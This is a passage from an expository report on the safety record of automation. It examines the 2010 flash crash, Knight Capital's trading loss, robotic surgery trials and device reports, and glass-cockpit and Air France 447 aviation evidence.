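
This uncertainty matters less in judging the promise of insurance. The strategy depended on selling during a steep fall, and when the fall came, its users could make only a fraction of the sales it required.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

In 2010, when most of the trading that mattered was electronic, a crash and recovery took 36 minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their report at length.

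At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, a popular future on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to make up 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished. Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb, because it rises when traders hurriedly pass contracts among themselves, and a program that follows volume then sells faster.

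High-frequency traders and others bought the contracts at first. Arbitrageurs bought them and sold stocks to offset the purchases, as in 1987. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds, after which futures prices steadied and began to rise.

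Many individual stocks and funds kept falling for several minutes because buyers had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange. By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels, and exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

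Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including which accounts bought and sold. From more than 15,000 accounts, they identified those that bought and sold constantly without building up large holdings, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These accounts did 34 percent of the trading over the previous three days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

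They used a statistical test to check whether the second-to-second relationship between traders' holdings and prices changed during the crash. As prices fell, it did not change significantly for high-frequency traders, but it did for slower market makers, who also bought and sold all day.

This finding is less reassuring than it sounds. Together, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, against a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and prices fell further. In *The Flash Crash*, a draft of the same research, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two findings are compatible, since getting rid of contracts within seconds does little harm on a calm day but adds to the selling when buyers are scarce.

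### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed stocks. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of an old piece of software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the series of errors behind the loss.

Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function named Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch for another purpose. A technician did not install it on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

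When the market opened, that server switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should have. The system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent.

Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the machine sending the orders. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

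Since 2011, the SEC had already required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and Knight's own review had concluded that it complied. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013) and merged with another trading firm within a year of the accident.

Human brokers probably make more errors per order than computers do, but the SEC has warned that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event." A person filling 212 orders by hand could not have made 4 million trades in one morning.

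### Trading on ordinary days

On most days automation has made markets work better. The Government Office for Science reviewed the evidence with more than 150 academics and experts and found that trading costs had fallen for both small and large investors. The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had narrowed, and prices reflected information better. The office warned against overstating these gains. It linked most of the fall in costs to changes in how markets were organized, which were closely tied to high-frequency trading. Automation therefore explains part of the improvement, but nobody has isolated how much.

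These are mostly gains in cost and convenience. On safety, the review found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile, but it identified a greater potential for liquidity to vanish occasionally. High-frequency traders now provided most of the standing offers to buy and sell. They had little capital, held small positions and, unlike the specialists they replaced, had no duty to keep trading when markets were under stress. That duty offered only limited protection, though, because in 1987 the specialists did not have enough money to stop the crash.

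*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) found that when prices jumped, high-frequency traders on average bought while others rushed to sell and sold while others rushed to buy, which softens the jump. It found little evidence that they caused extreme moves. However, they helped only when a single stock jumped. When several jumped at once, they took more liquidity than they supplied.

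Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *HFTs and Flash Events*, partly disagree. They studied crashes in 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010 and found that during extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds, high-frequency traders made the crash significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. Event length may explain some of the disagreement, because a trader can add to a fall in its first second and buy soon afterwards.

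The finding about several stocks at once matters more for safety. Suppose ten trading firms each withdraw from the market on one day in a hundred. The chance that all ten withdraw on the same day is practically zero if their reasons are unrelated, but one in a hundred if they all react to the same signal. Observers can't tell from ordinary days which case applies. Stability control in cars does not have this problem, because a faulty sensor in one car does not make the next car skid.

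### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far, so that people can check what is happening and buyers can return. The task force recommended such halts in 1988, partly because of events on Tuesday, October 20. When the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., most portfolio insurers could no longer sell, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. But the reason for the selling remained, and when futures trading resumed, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

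The five-second pause in 2010 had a more lasting effect, probably because most buyers had withdrawn only temporarily. Each case is a single episode, and prices might have reversed without a halt.

Trading halts can also do harm. On the Monday of the 1987 crash, the last 100 points of one steep fall came after reports that the NYSE might close. Some investors may have hurried to sell before a closure, although prices were already dropping fast.

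A halt on one exchange can move trading to others. On May 6, 2010, the NYSE slowed trading in several falling stocks, but orders went to exchanges that had not slowed and possibly had fewer buyers. CME Group points out that Accenture and two other stocks kept falling there while the futures were already recovering. The SEC responded within weeks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that new rules required all US exchanges to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes.

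US regulators later replaced these halts with price bands, which forbid trades too far above or below a stock's recent average price. Trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge of the band. A halt begins only after a bad trade has happened, but a band would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture. Neither measure stops a firm's faulty software from sending orders. That requires a working limit on the firm's own orders, which Knight lacked.

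### What a handful of crashes can prove

The record is consistent with automation bringing frequent small gains and rare large failures, but it is too short to prove this. According to the task force, only the crash of 1929 came close to the one-day fall of October 19, 1987, in the previous 65 years or so. One such event in 65 years is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,500 years. Counting crashes since 1987 therefore cannot show whether automation has doubled the risk or halved it. The 1929 crash happened without computers, so a crash in an automated market is not by itself evidence against automation.

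Individual failures are good evidence of how automated trading can go wrong. Regulators had records of nearly every trade in 1987 and 2010, and could trace Knight's mistake to a single server. The records show that automated selling can exceed what buyers can absorb, and that a small software error can cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone understands it. They cannot show how often either will happen.

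The size of the routine gains does not settle the matter either. If automation saved investors one cent a share, the savings would equal Knight's loss after 46 billion shares, which Americans trade within weeks. Losses like Knight's would therefore be small compared with the gains. The same comparison cannot be made for October 20, 1987, when the credit system nearly broke down, because no one knows how much a breakdown would have cost.

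Recent warnings about AI concern the same kind of shared failure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that firms relying on the same models and data might trade in increasingly similar ways. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 advised regulators to consider whether they needed new or modified circuit breakers. These forecasts of harm deserve the same scrutiny as forecasts of safety. Portfolio insurance is a precedent for this kind of similar trading, but the likelihood of a repeat can't be estimated from the 1987 crash.

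Smaller failures could help fill the gap because there are more of them to count. The FAA team made the same point about cockpits when it urged airlines to study near misses. Knight had a warning from a smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send out bad orders.

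## Robotic surgery since 2000

Hospitals can randomly assign patients to have the same operation with or without a robot, whereas nobody can rerun the crash of 1987 without the computers. Several thousand patients have taken part in such randomized trials, so forecasts about surgical robots have been tested more strictly than most forecasts about automation.

Most surgical robots provide less automation than the word "robot" suggests. In the usual system, the surgeon sits at a console near the patient and moves a pair of hand controls, and the machine's arms copy the movements inside the patient's body. The machine holds the camera still, which is an assistant's job in ordinary keyhole surgery. It also filters out hand tremor and scales large movements down to small ones. The surgeon still decides where to cut and steers every cut. Trials of these robots therefore test whether mechanical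 help makes surgery safer, not whether a machine could make the decisions, as stability control does when it brakes a wheel automatically. A few machines do carry out a planned step alone, such as milling bone for an implant.

### What people expected

In keyhole surgery, or laparoscopy, the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long, straight instruments. These are awkward in a tight space such as the pelvis, where surgeons operate on rectal cancer. In *Robotic-assisted surgery compared with laparoscopic resection surgery for rectal cancer*, Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2019) write that robots arrived "with the promise to eliminate many of the technical difficulties" of laparoscopy. The robot's instruments bend like a wrist, and the surgeon sees the operation in three dimensions.

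Steadier instruments and a better view were expected to reduce complications and conversions. A conversion is a switch to open surgery, with a large cut, partway through a keyhole operation. According to *Essential Updates 2024–2026*, a review of bowel cancer surgery, specialists regarded conversion as the most direct measure of whether the robot overcame the limits of straight instruments. But conversion mainly indicates that an operation was difficult. A surgeon who converts early may be preventing an injury, so fewer conversions do not necessarily mean less harm.

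### The ROLARR trial

The ROLARR trial compared robotic with ordinary laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer. Between 2011 and 2014, 40 surgeons in 10 countries enrolled 471 patients, and the main results appeared in 2017. To calculate how many patients they needed, the planners had to predict how often surgeons would convert to open surgery. An earlier British trial of laparoscopy had found a conversion rate of 34 percent. The planners lowered this to 25 percent because technique had improved since then, and they assumed that the robot would halve it to 12.5 percent.

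The 50 percent reduction in the odds of conversion was partly a forecast and partly a target. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, describe it as the smallest benefit that the trial team considered clinically important.

In the trial, surgeons converted to open surgery in 12.2 percent of laparoscopic operations and 8.1 percent of robotic ones. The planners' biggest mistake was overestimating the laparoscopic rate. It turned out to be about what they had expected with the robot, which left much less room for improvement.

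The difference of 4.1 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 9.6 points in the robot's favor to 1.4 points against it. That rules out the 12.5-point gain in the planning figures but not a halving of the conversion rate, because the interval for the odds of conversion runs from 69 percent lower with the robot to 21 percent higher. Because conversions were so rare, the trial was too small to show whether the robot reduced them. By the standard formula, detecting a fall from 12.2 percent to half that rate would have taken at least 700 patients.

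The results for actual harm were less encouraging. During the operation, 15.3 percent of patients in the robotic group and 14.8 percent in the laparoscopic group had complications, and within 30 days after it, 33.1 and 31.7 percent did. After three years, 23 patients in each group had died, and Jayne and colleagues found no difference in how often the cancer came back. The robotic operations took 37 minutes longer on average and cost £980 more, excluding the price of the robot.

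Two of the leading investigators, Jayne and Pigazzi, had worked for the main manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, supervising surgeons who were learning to use its system. Any bias from that work should have made the robot look better, so it is unlikely to explain why the trial found so little difference.

### How much the surgeon's experience mattered

Surgeons could join the ROLARR trial after 30 keyhole operations for rectal cancer, at least 10 of them robotic. The typical patient's surgeon had already done 91 laparoscopic operations and 50 robotic ones. The trial therefore compared a method most surgeons had mastered with one many were still learning.

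Corrigan and colleagues had planned for this problem by asking the surgeons every three months how many operations of each kind they had done. The table gives their estimates for a surgeon with 91 earlier laparoscopic operations. A ratio of 1 means the odds of conversion were the same with and without the robot.

| Earlier robotic operations | Odds of conversion, robotic ÷ laparoscopic | 95 percent range |
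|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In the ROLARR model, the ratio falls by slightly more than half each time a surgeon's robotic experience doubles. Earlier studies had suggested surgeons needed only about 20 to 35 robotic operations to learn the technique, according to *Functional outcomes after laparoscopic versus robotic-assisted rectal resection*. At 30 operations, the ROLARR model shows no advantage, although the range is wide.

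These estimates are fragile because they depend on 47 conversions, only 19 of them in robotic operations. Experience was also not assigned at random, so surgeons who had done 100 robotic operations may have been more skillful to begin with, or worked in better hospitals. But every surgeon in the trial did both kinds of operation, and those with more robotic experience converted their laparoscopic operations about as often as the others, which counts against that explanation. Practice with the robot probably did reduce conversions, but the analysis doesn't cover complications.

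### The REAL trial

A larger Chinese trial, REAL, began in 2016 with surgeons who had already learned the procedures. It assigned 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum to robotic or laparoscopic surgery, and the published analysis covers 1,171 of them. BJS Academy's *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)* (2023) reports complications in 16.2 percent of patients after robotic surgery and 23.1 percent after laparoscopic surgery, or about one fewer patient with complications for every 14 or 15 treated. Cancer remained at or near the edge of the removed tissue in 4 percent of patients in the robotic group and 7.2 percent in the laparoscopic group.

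*Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery for middle and low rectal cancer (REAL)*, by Xu, Yuan and colleagues, reports the trial's early figures, including conversion rates, so ROLARR's planning figures can be compared with both results.

| | Laparoscopic | Robotic | Relative reduction | Conversions avoided per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROLARR, planning figures | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 125 |
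| ROLARR, result | 12.2% | 8.1% | 34% (could be chance) | 41 |
| REAL, result | 3.9% | 1.7% | 56% | 22 |

The assumption that the robot would halve conversions looks about right. *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026* (Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão, 2026) includes a pooled analysis of 15 trials in which the reduction was 47 percent. Yet the number of conversions avoided was far below the planning figure, because laparoscopic surgeons kept improving while the robots spread, which left fewer conversions to prevent.

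The long-term results of REAL came out in 2025. *Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), a summary from the European Society of Coloproctology, gives the three-year figures. Cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6 percent of patients after robotic surgery and 4.0 percent after laparoscopic surgery. Disease-free survival, the share of patients alive without the cancer returning, was 87.2 percent in the robotic group and 83.4 percent in the laparoscopic group. Overall survival was 94.7 percent and 93.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients also had better urinary and sexual function in the first months after robotic surgery, a benefit ROLARR had not found.

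### Why the two trials differ

The most obvious difference is the surgeons' experience. REAL required surgeons to have completed their learning curve, and Peking University (2025) describes all 11 hospitals as high-volume centers. That fits the ROLARR estimates for experienced surgeons.

The patients also differed. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* notes that REAL excluded tumors in the upper rectum, where there is more room and a robot helps less. But only about 30 percent of the tumors in ROLARR were in the upper rectum, so this difference can explain only part of the gap.

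Some of the difference in complications between the trials may be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the published counts, results this far apart would occur about 5 percent of the time even if the robot's true effect were identical in both. REAL's figure also covers only complications that needed at least drug treatment, while ROLARR's includes milder ones. *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer* notes that these complications were a secondary outcome in REAL, which was designed mainly to measure whether cancer returned. The surgeons knew which method they had used, which could have affected what they recorded and when they sent patients home. The pathologists who examined the removed tissue did not know, so the finding about its edges is more reliable.

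REAL is good evidence that a robot can make this operation safer when an expert uses it. It resembles NHTSA's track tests of anti-lock brakes, where expert drivers did everything right, but REAL measured harm to real patients. It is less certain how much of this benefit ordinary hospitals can expect. Silva-Vaz and colleagues favor the robot, but recommend it only for centers with enough expertise and enough patients. Elsewhere, they prefer laparoscopic surgery by an expert. The pooled trials also found no significant difference in several common complications, including infected wounds and leaks where the surgeon had rejoined the bowel.

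### Prostate, bladder and cervical cancer

For some operations, the main alternative to robotic surgery was open surgery, so trials compared the two. An Australian trial of prostate removal, published in 2016, found similar urinary and sexual function after either method. In the American RAZOR trial of bladder removal (2018), cancer progressed about equally often with both. Neither result supports a forecast of much better outcomes, although the smaller cuts made in robotic surgery can shorten recovery.

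The LACC trial compared open removal of the uterus for cervical cancer with minimally invasive surgery, meaning laparoscopy with or without a robot. Surgeons had expected the smaller cuts to make recovery easier without affecting the cancer. But in the results, reported in 2018, women who had minimally invasive surgery were more likely to have the cancer return and more likely to die.

Most of those operations did not involve a robot, so LACC is evidence against keyhole surgery for this cancer, not against robots specifically. It is still relevant to robots because hospitals had used them to do more keyhole operations. The result also shows that early outcomes are an incomplete test of safety, since a patient can lose less blood and go home sooner but be worse off three years later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a public warning after studies of robotic surgery for cervical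 and breast cancer raised similar concerns.

### Gallbladder removal and the cost of learning

Laparoscopy had already made gallbladder removal routine and fairly safe when American surgeons began using robots for it. Surgeons most want to avoid injuring the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. A severe injury to the duct requires another major operation.

*Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of about a million patients in Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people. The number of robotic operations grew from 211 in 2010 to 6,507 in 2019. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair followed 0.7 percent of robotic operations and 0.2 percent of laparoscopic ones. Overall complications were equally common after both types of operation, at just over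 20 percent.

These patients were not randomly assigned, and surgeons might have chosen the robot for harder cases. The robotic patients did have slightly more chronic illnesses, but more of them had planned rather than urgent operations and fewer had an inflamed gallbladder, which suggests easier surgery. To depend less on the surgeon's choice, Kalata and colleagues also ran an analysis based on how common robotic gallbladder removal had been in each patient's region the year before. That affects a patient's chance of getting the robot but should have little to do with how ill the patient is. This analysis reduced the gap in injury rates to 0.4 percent against 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent range for the ratio of 1.14 to 2.63. Two extra injuries per 1,000 operations is therefore a more cautious estimate than five.

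Inexperience could account for many of these injuries. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, also based on American records from 2010 to 2019, found that injuries became rarer as surgeons gained experience with the robot. It estimated that a surgeon would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of laparoscopy. Of the surgeons studied, 87 percent had done fewer than 10. The true number needed could be quite different, because the estimate depends heavily on the few surgeons who did many.

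Learning-curve harm is the extra harm patients suffer while their surgeon is getting used to a new tool. A lasting effect, good or bad, remains once the surgeon has mastered it. For rectal cancer, the evidence suggests that robotic surgery has little or no benefit while surgeons are learning and a real benefit afterwards. For gallbladder removal, the evidence shows harm during learning and has not yet shown a safety benefit afterwards. Even at the hospitals that used the robot most, the injury rate was 0.6 percent with the robot and 0.2 percent without it. That difference could be a lasting effect, or it could be learning-curve harm, since a busy hospital may have many beginners.

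The distinction also matters less when learning takes this long. A surgeon who does 10 robotic gallbladder removals a year would need at least 30 years to reach 300. If the extra risk over those 300 operations averages two injuries per 1,000, training one surgeon causes about 0.6 extra bile duct injuries. A surgeon whose injury rate then only matches that of the old method never makes up for them. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* raises the possibility that surgeons use this common operation to qualify on the robot before moving to others. In that case, some of the harm to gallbladder patients comes from training that benefits patients with other diseases, and a study of only one type of operation would give a misleading picture of the robot's overall effect.

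### Reports of device failures

Trials of a few hundred patients can miss rare machine faults, so researchers look for them in the FDA's public database of suspected device problems. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, used software to search the database for 2000 to 2013 and found 10,624 reports involving surgical robots, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. American surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

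Many of the faults have no equivalent when a surgeon operates by hand. Burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into patients in 14.7 percent of the reports, and instruments moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6 percent. Surgical teams had to restart the system in 3.1 percent and switch from the robot to another method in 7.3 percent. Forecasts based on steadier hands and a better view leave out harm from these faults, just as forecasts for automatic brakes can leave out crashes caused by needless braking.

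As Alemzadeh and colleagues warn, the reports cannot show whether robotic surgery is more dangerous than other surgery. A report means only that somebody suspected the device, and many patients who died were seriously ill. Ordinary instruments fail too. In ROLARR, where staff recorded problems in both groups, equipment failed in 3.4 percent of robotic operations and 2.6 percent of laparoscopic ones.

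The database also misses most faults. Its reports amount to about 0.6 percent of robotic operations, whereas studies by individual hospitals found malfunctions in 3 percent on average. If those hospitals were typical, about four in five malfunctions went unreported. The records of deaths and injuries are probably more complete, because manufacturers must report them. The reported rate of deaths and injuries stayed near 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 to 2013, but this is only weak evidence that the robots' safety didn't change.

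More recent data also have problems. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study in the medical journal *The BMJ* of reports in which manufacturers bundle many incidents together. The FDA announced in 2019 that it had ended a program that allowed such reports, but it kept allowing them through unpublished exemptions. In 11 percent of these reports, the manufacturer wrongly indicated that there was only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events uncounted. The study covered medical devices in general, so it does not show how many of the uncounted events involved robots.

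### AI navigation and autonomous robots

Some newer systems automate part of the surgeon's judgment. During sinus operations, the TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that it had added machine learning, which identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest safe route between two points. The company called this "a leap forward" but gave no figure for the improvement it was forecasting.

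Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, compares reports to the FDA about the TruDi surgical system before and after AI was added to it. In about three years without AI, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. In about four years with AI, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

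The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold. The risk per operation would be unchanged if surgeons had also used the system nine times as often, but nobody has published the counts needed to check. News of the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure AI's effect on the risk.

A trial before sale would have helped, but the FDA does not require tests on patients for most AI devices, a group that includes software for reading medical images. Manufacturers can instead show that a device resembles an earlier one, even one without AI. Reuters cites research on 60 AI devices that had been recalled a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 43 percent came within a year of authorization, about twice the share for all devices authorized under similar rules.

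Fully autonomous surgery would directly test the claim that machines can replace a surgeon's decisions, but it has not produced outcome data from ordinary patients. Regulators are still deciding what evidence to ask for. Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, reports that the FDA published 50 pages of draft requirements in September 2026 and scheduled a workshop for December 2 and 3 on robots that operate autonomously or at a distance.

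In the best-known experiment so far, reported in 2025 by a team at Johns Hopkins University, a robot clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders, outside the body, without a surgeon steering it. All eight attempts succeeded. This is a considerable technical achievement, but eight successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 percent. Ordinary laparoscopy causes a severe bile duct injury in about 0.2 percent of patients. An autonomous robot would have to complete about 1,500 operations on people without causing such an injury to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower.

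## Cockpit automation after 2000: light aircraft, Air France 447 and the 737 MAX

In the early 2000s, manufacturers of light aircraft kept building many of the same models but replaced the dials with screens. Nobody has randomly assigned pilots to cockpits, as the rectal cancer trials assigned patients to robotic surgery, but this change came fairly close to such an experiment. In these "glass cockpits," a computer combines the main flight instruments on one display, and a second display shows maps, weather and terrain. Many also have an autopilot that can fly almost all of a trip through cloud. Hardly any new light aircraft had a glass cockpit before 2002, but by 2006 more than 90 percent of new piston-engined ones did.

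### The NTSB's study of light aircraft

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, expected the change to make flying safer, but did not predict by how much, and designed a study to test this. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010), the NTSB took 8,364 single-engine aircraft built from 2002 to 2006, sorted them by cockpit type and looked up their accidents through 2008. It calculated accident rates per flight hour for 2006 and 2007 only, using an FAA survey of how much people flew. Plane & Pilot's *Is Glass Safer?* gives those rates.

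| | Dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 2,848 | 5,516 |
| Accidents, 2002–08 | 141 | 125 |
| Of these, fatal | 23 (16%) | 39 (31%) |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–07 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006–07 | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The glass aircraft had fewer accidents, but each had flown less, and the two groups had about the same accident rate per hour. An accident in a glass aircraft was about twice as likely to kill someone, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 250 comparisons. The fatal accident rates are less reliable because they cover two years with few fatal crashes, and only 33 percent of glass users and 25 percent of the others answered the survey. The NTSB concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) that the new displays had "not yet resulted in the anticipated improvement in safety."

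Plane & Pilot objected that the study compared different kinds of flying. Instructors used aircraft with dials more, and training accidents tend to happen at low speed near a runway, where people survive. Glass aircraft made longer trips and spent more time in cloud. This probably explains part of the gap, but Flight Safety Foundation notes that glass aircraft had higher fatal accident rates in both good and bad weather, and both by day and by night. The pilots who crashed glass aircraft were also more experienced and better qualified. The magazine's own comparison has a similar weakness, because it sets 1.65 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in glass aircraft against 1.89 for all personal and business flying, much of it in far older aircraft.

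The reason pilots of aircraft with glass cockpits made riskier trips also matters. If people who already flew long distances in bad weather were the ones who bought glass cockpits, the comparison made the technology look more dangerous than it was. But if the maps and autopilot led pilots to make trips they would otherwise have canceled, the extra deaths are part of the technology's effect, and correcting for the type of trip would hide this risk compensation. Nobody knows which flights the same pilots would have made with conventional dials.

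Kenny made a fairer comparison by looking within groups of similar aircraft in *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, a report from the safety institute of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) on accidents from 2001 to 2010. Kenny didn't have flight hours for each model, so the report used aircraft-years (one aircraft in service for one year is one aircraft-year). The rates below are calculated from the report's counts, with the number of fatal accidents in parentheses.

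| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years | Dials | Glass cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28, often used for training | 0.9 (31) | 0.6 (4) |
| Older designs with more powerful engines | 1.2 (60) | 0.7 (12) |
| Cirrus and Columbia, fast new designs | 1.9 (6) | 1.8 (43) |
| All together | 1.1 (97) | 1.3 (59) |

Aircraft with glass cockpits had a higher fatal accident rate overall than aircraft with dials, though not in any of the three groups, because about half of their time in service was in Cirrus and Columbia models, which had a high fatal accident rate with either cockpit. Those models made up about 4 percent of the time in service for aircraft with dials. If the aircraft with dials had had the same fatal accident rate as the glass aircraft in each group, they would have had about 64 fatal accidents instead of 97.

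That suggests a reduction of about a third, but the apparent benefit comes almost entirely from 16 fatal accidents in the two older groups, and the margin of error includes the possibility of no benefit. Glass aircraft also had more takeoff and landing accidents in every group, most of them nonfatal. Another reason for caution is that AOPA has removed the full report from its website and has not set a date for republishing it, according to a note on *Report compares glass, analog panel safety*.

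Later figures are more favorable. *Accident Rates, Causes, and Occupant Injury Involving High-Performance General Aviation Aircraft* (Boyd and Howell, 2020) compared Cirrus aircraft built since 2002 with older Bonanza and Mooney models. In each year from 2013 to 2017, the Cirrus accident rate was 39 to 75 percent lower. The share of Cirrus accidents that were fatal started higher but fell by half over the decade. Fatal accidents of the kinds that better displays should prevent, such as those in which pilots become disoriented, were more than 80 percent rarer.

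This is what we would expect if the equipment made flying safer only once pilots had learned to use it, much as surgeons needed practice with their robots. But Cirrus aircraft were newer than the others and have a parachute for the whole airplane, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the displays. The NTSB may have been right to forecast a benefit but wrong about how soon it would arrive.

General Aviation News (2026) reports that complaints about automation grew from 8.6 percent of pilots' confidential safety reports in 2015 to 11.2 percent in 2024. The increase does not show that the equipment became more dangerous, because the share would rise anyway as autopilots became more common.

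### Air France 447

The NTSB also described a 2007 case in New Mexico in which a glass-cockpit aircraft had a blockage in its pitot tube, the probe that measures airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. With conventional instruments, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed reading. The computerized display also lost altitude and rate of climb, and indicated only that its air data computer had failed.

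Two years later, a similar blockage contributed to a much worse accident. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode, alternate law, that lacked the usual protection against stalling. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) reports that the captain had already left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls.

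The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, it was outside the range in which it could fly safely. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew did not recognize the stall. When the aircraft became very slow, its computers rejected the airspeed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could then set the warning off again. The descent lasted under four and a half minutes, according to Flight Safety Foundation. All 228 people aboard died.

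According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed readings. They had never been taught these skills, so the accident is not proof that automation makes pilots forget how to fly, although people often cite it as such. Automation contributed by making such training seem unnecessary, since the autopilot almost always flew the jet at that altitude.

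On Air France 447, the stall protection and the autopilot both depended on airspeed data, so one fault disabled both when the crew most needed help. Accident records still suggest that this protection prevents many losses of control, and other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and kept flying. The crash shows that a forecast has to include the possibility that a crew will fail after losing both systems, but one crash cannot show how often that will happen.

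### Which skills pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation while the researchers graded them and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. All 16 had practiced flying on basic instruments in their early training, but only two said they still did so at least sometimes.

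The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and handle the controls. They sometimes strayed from the assigned speed or height, but not often enough to suggest that they had forgotten how to fly. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight. When the researchers took away the computer that normally handles navigation, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Six pilots did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing.

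The researchers then introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the alerts that would identify them. In one case, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning activated. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Fourteen pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added engine power.

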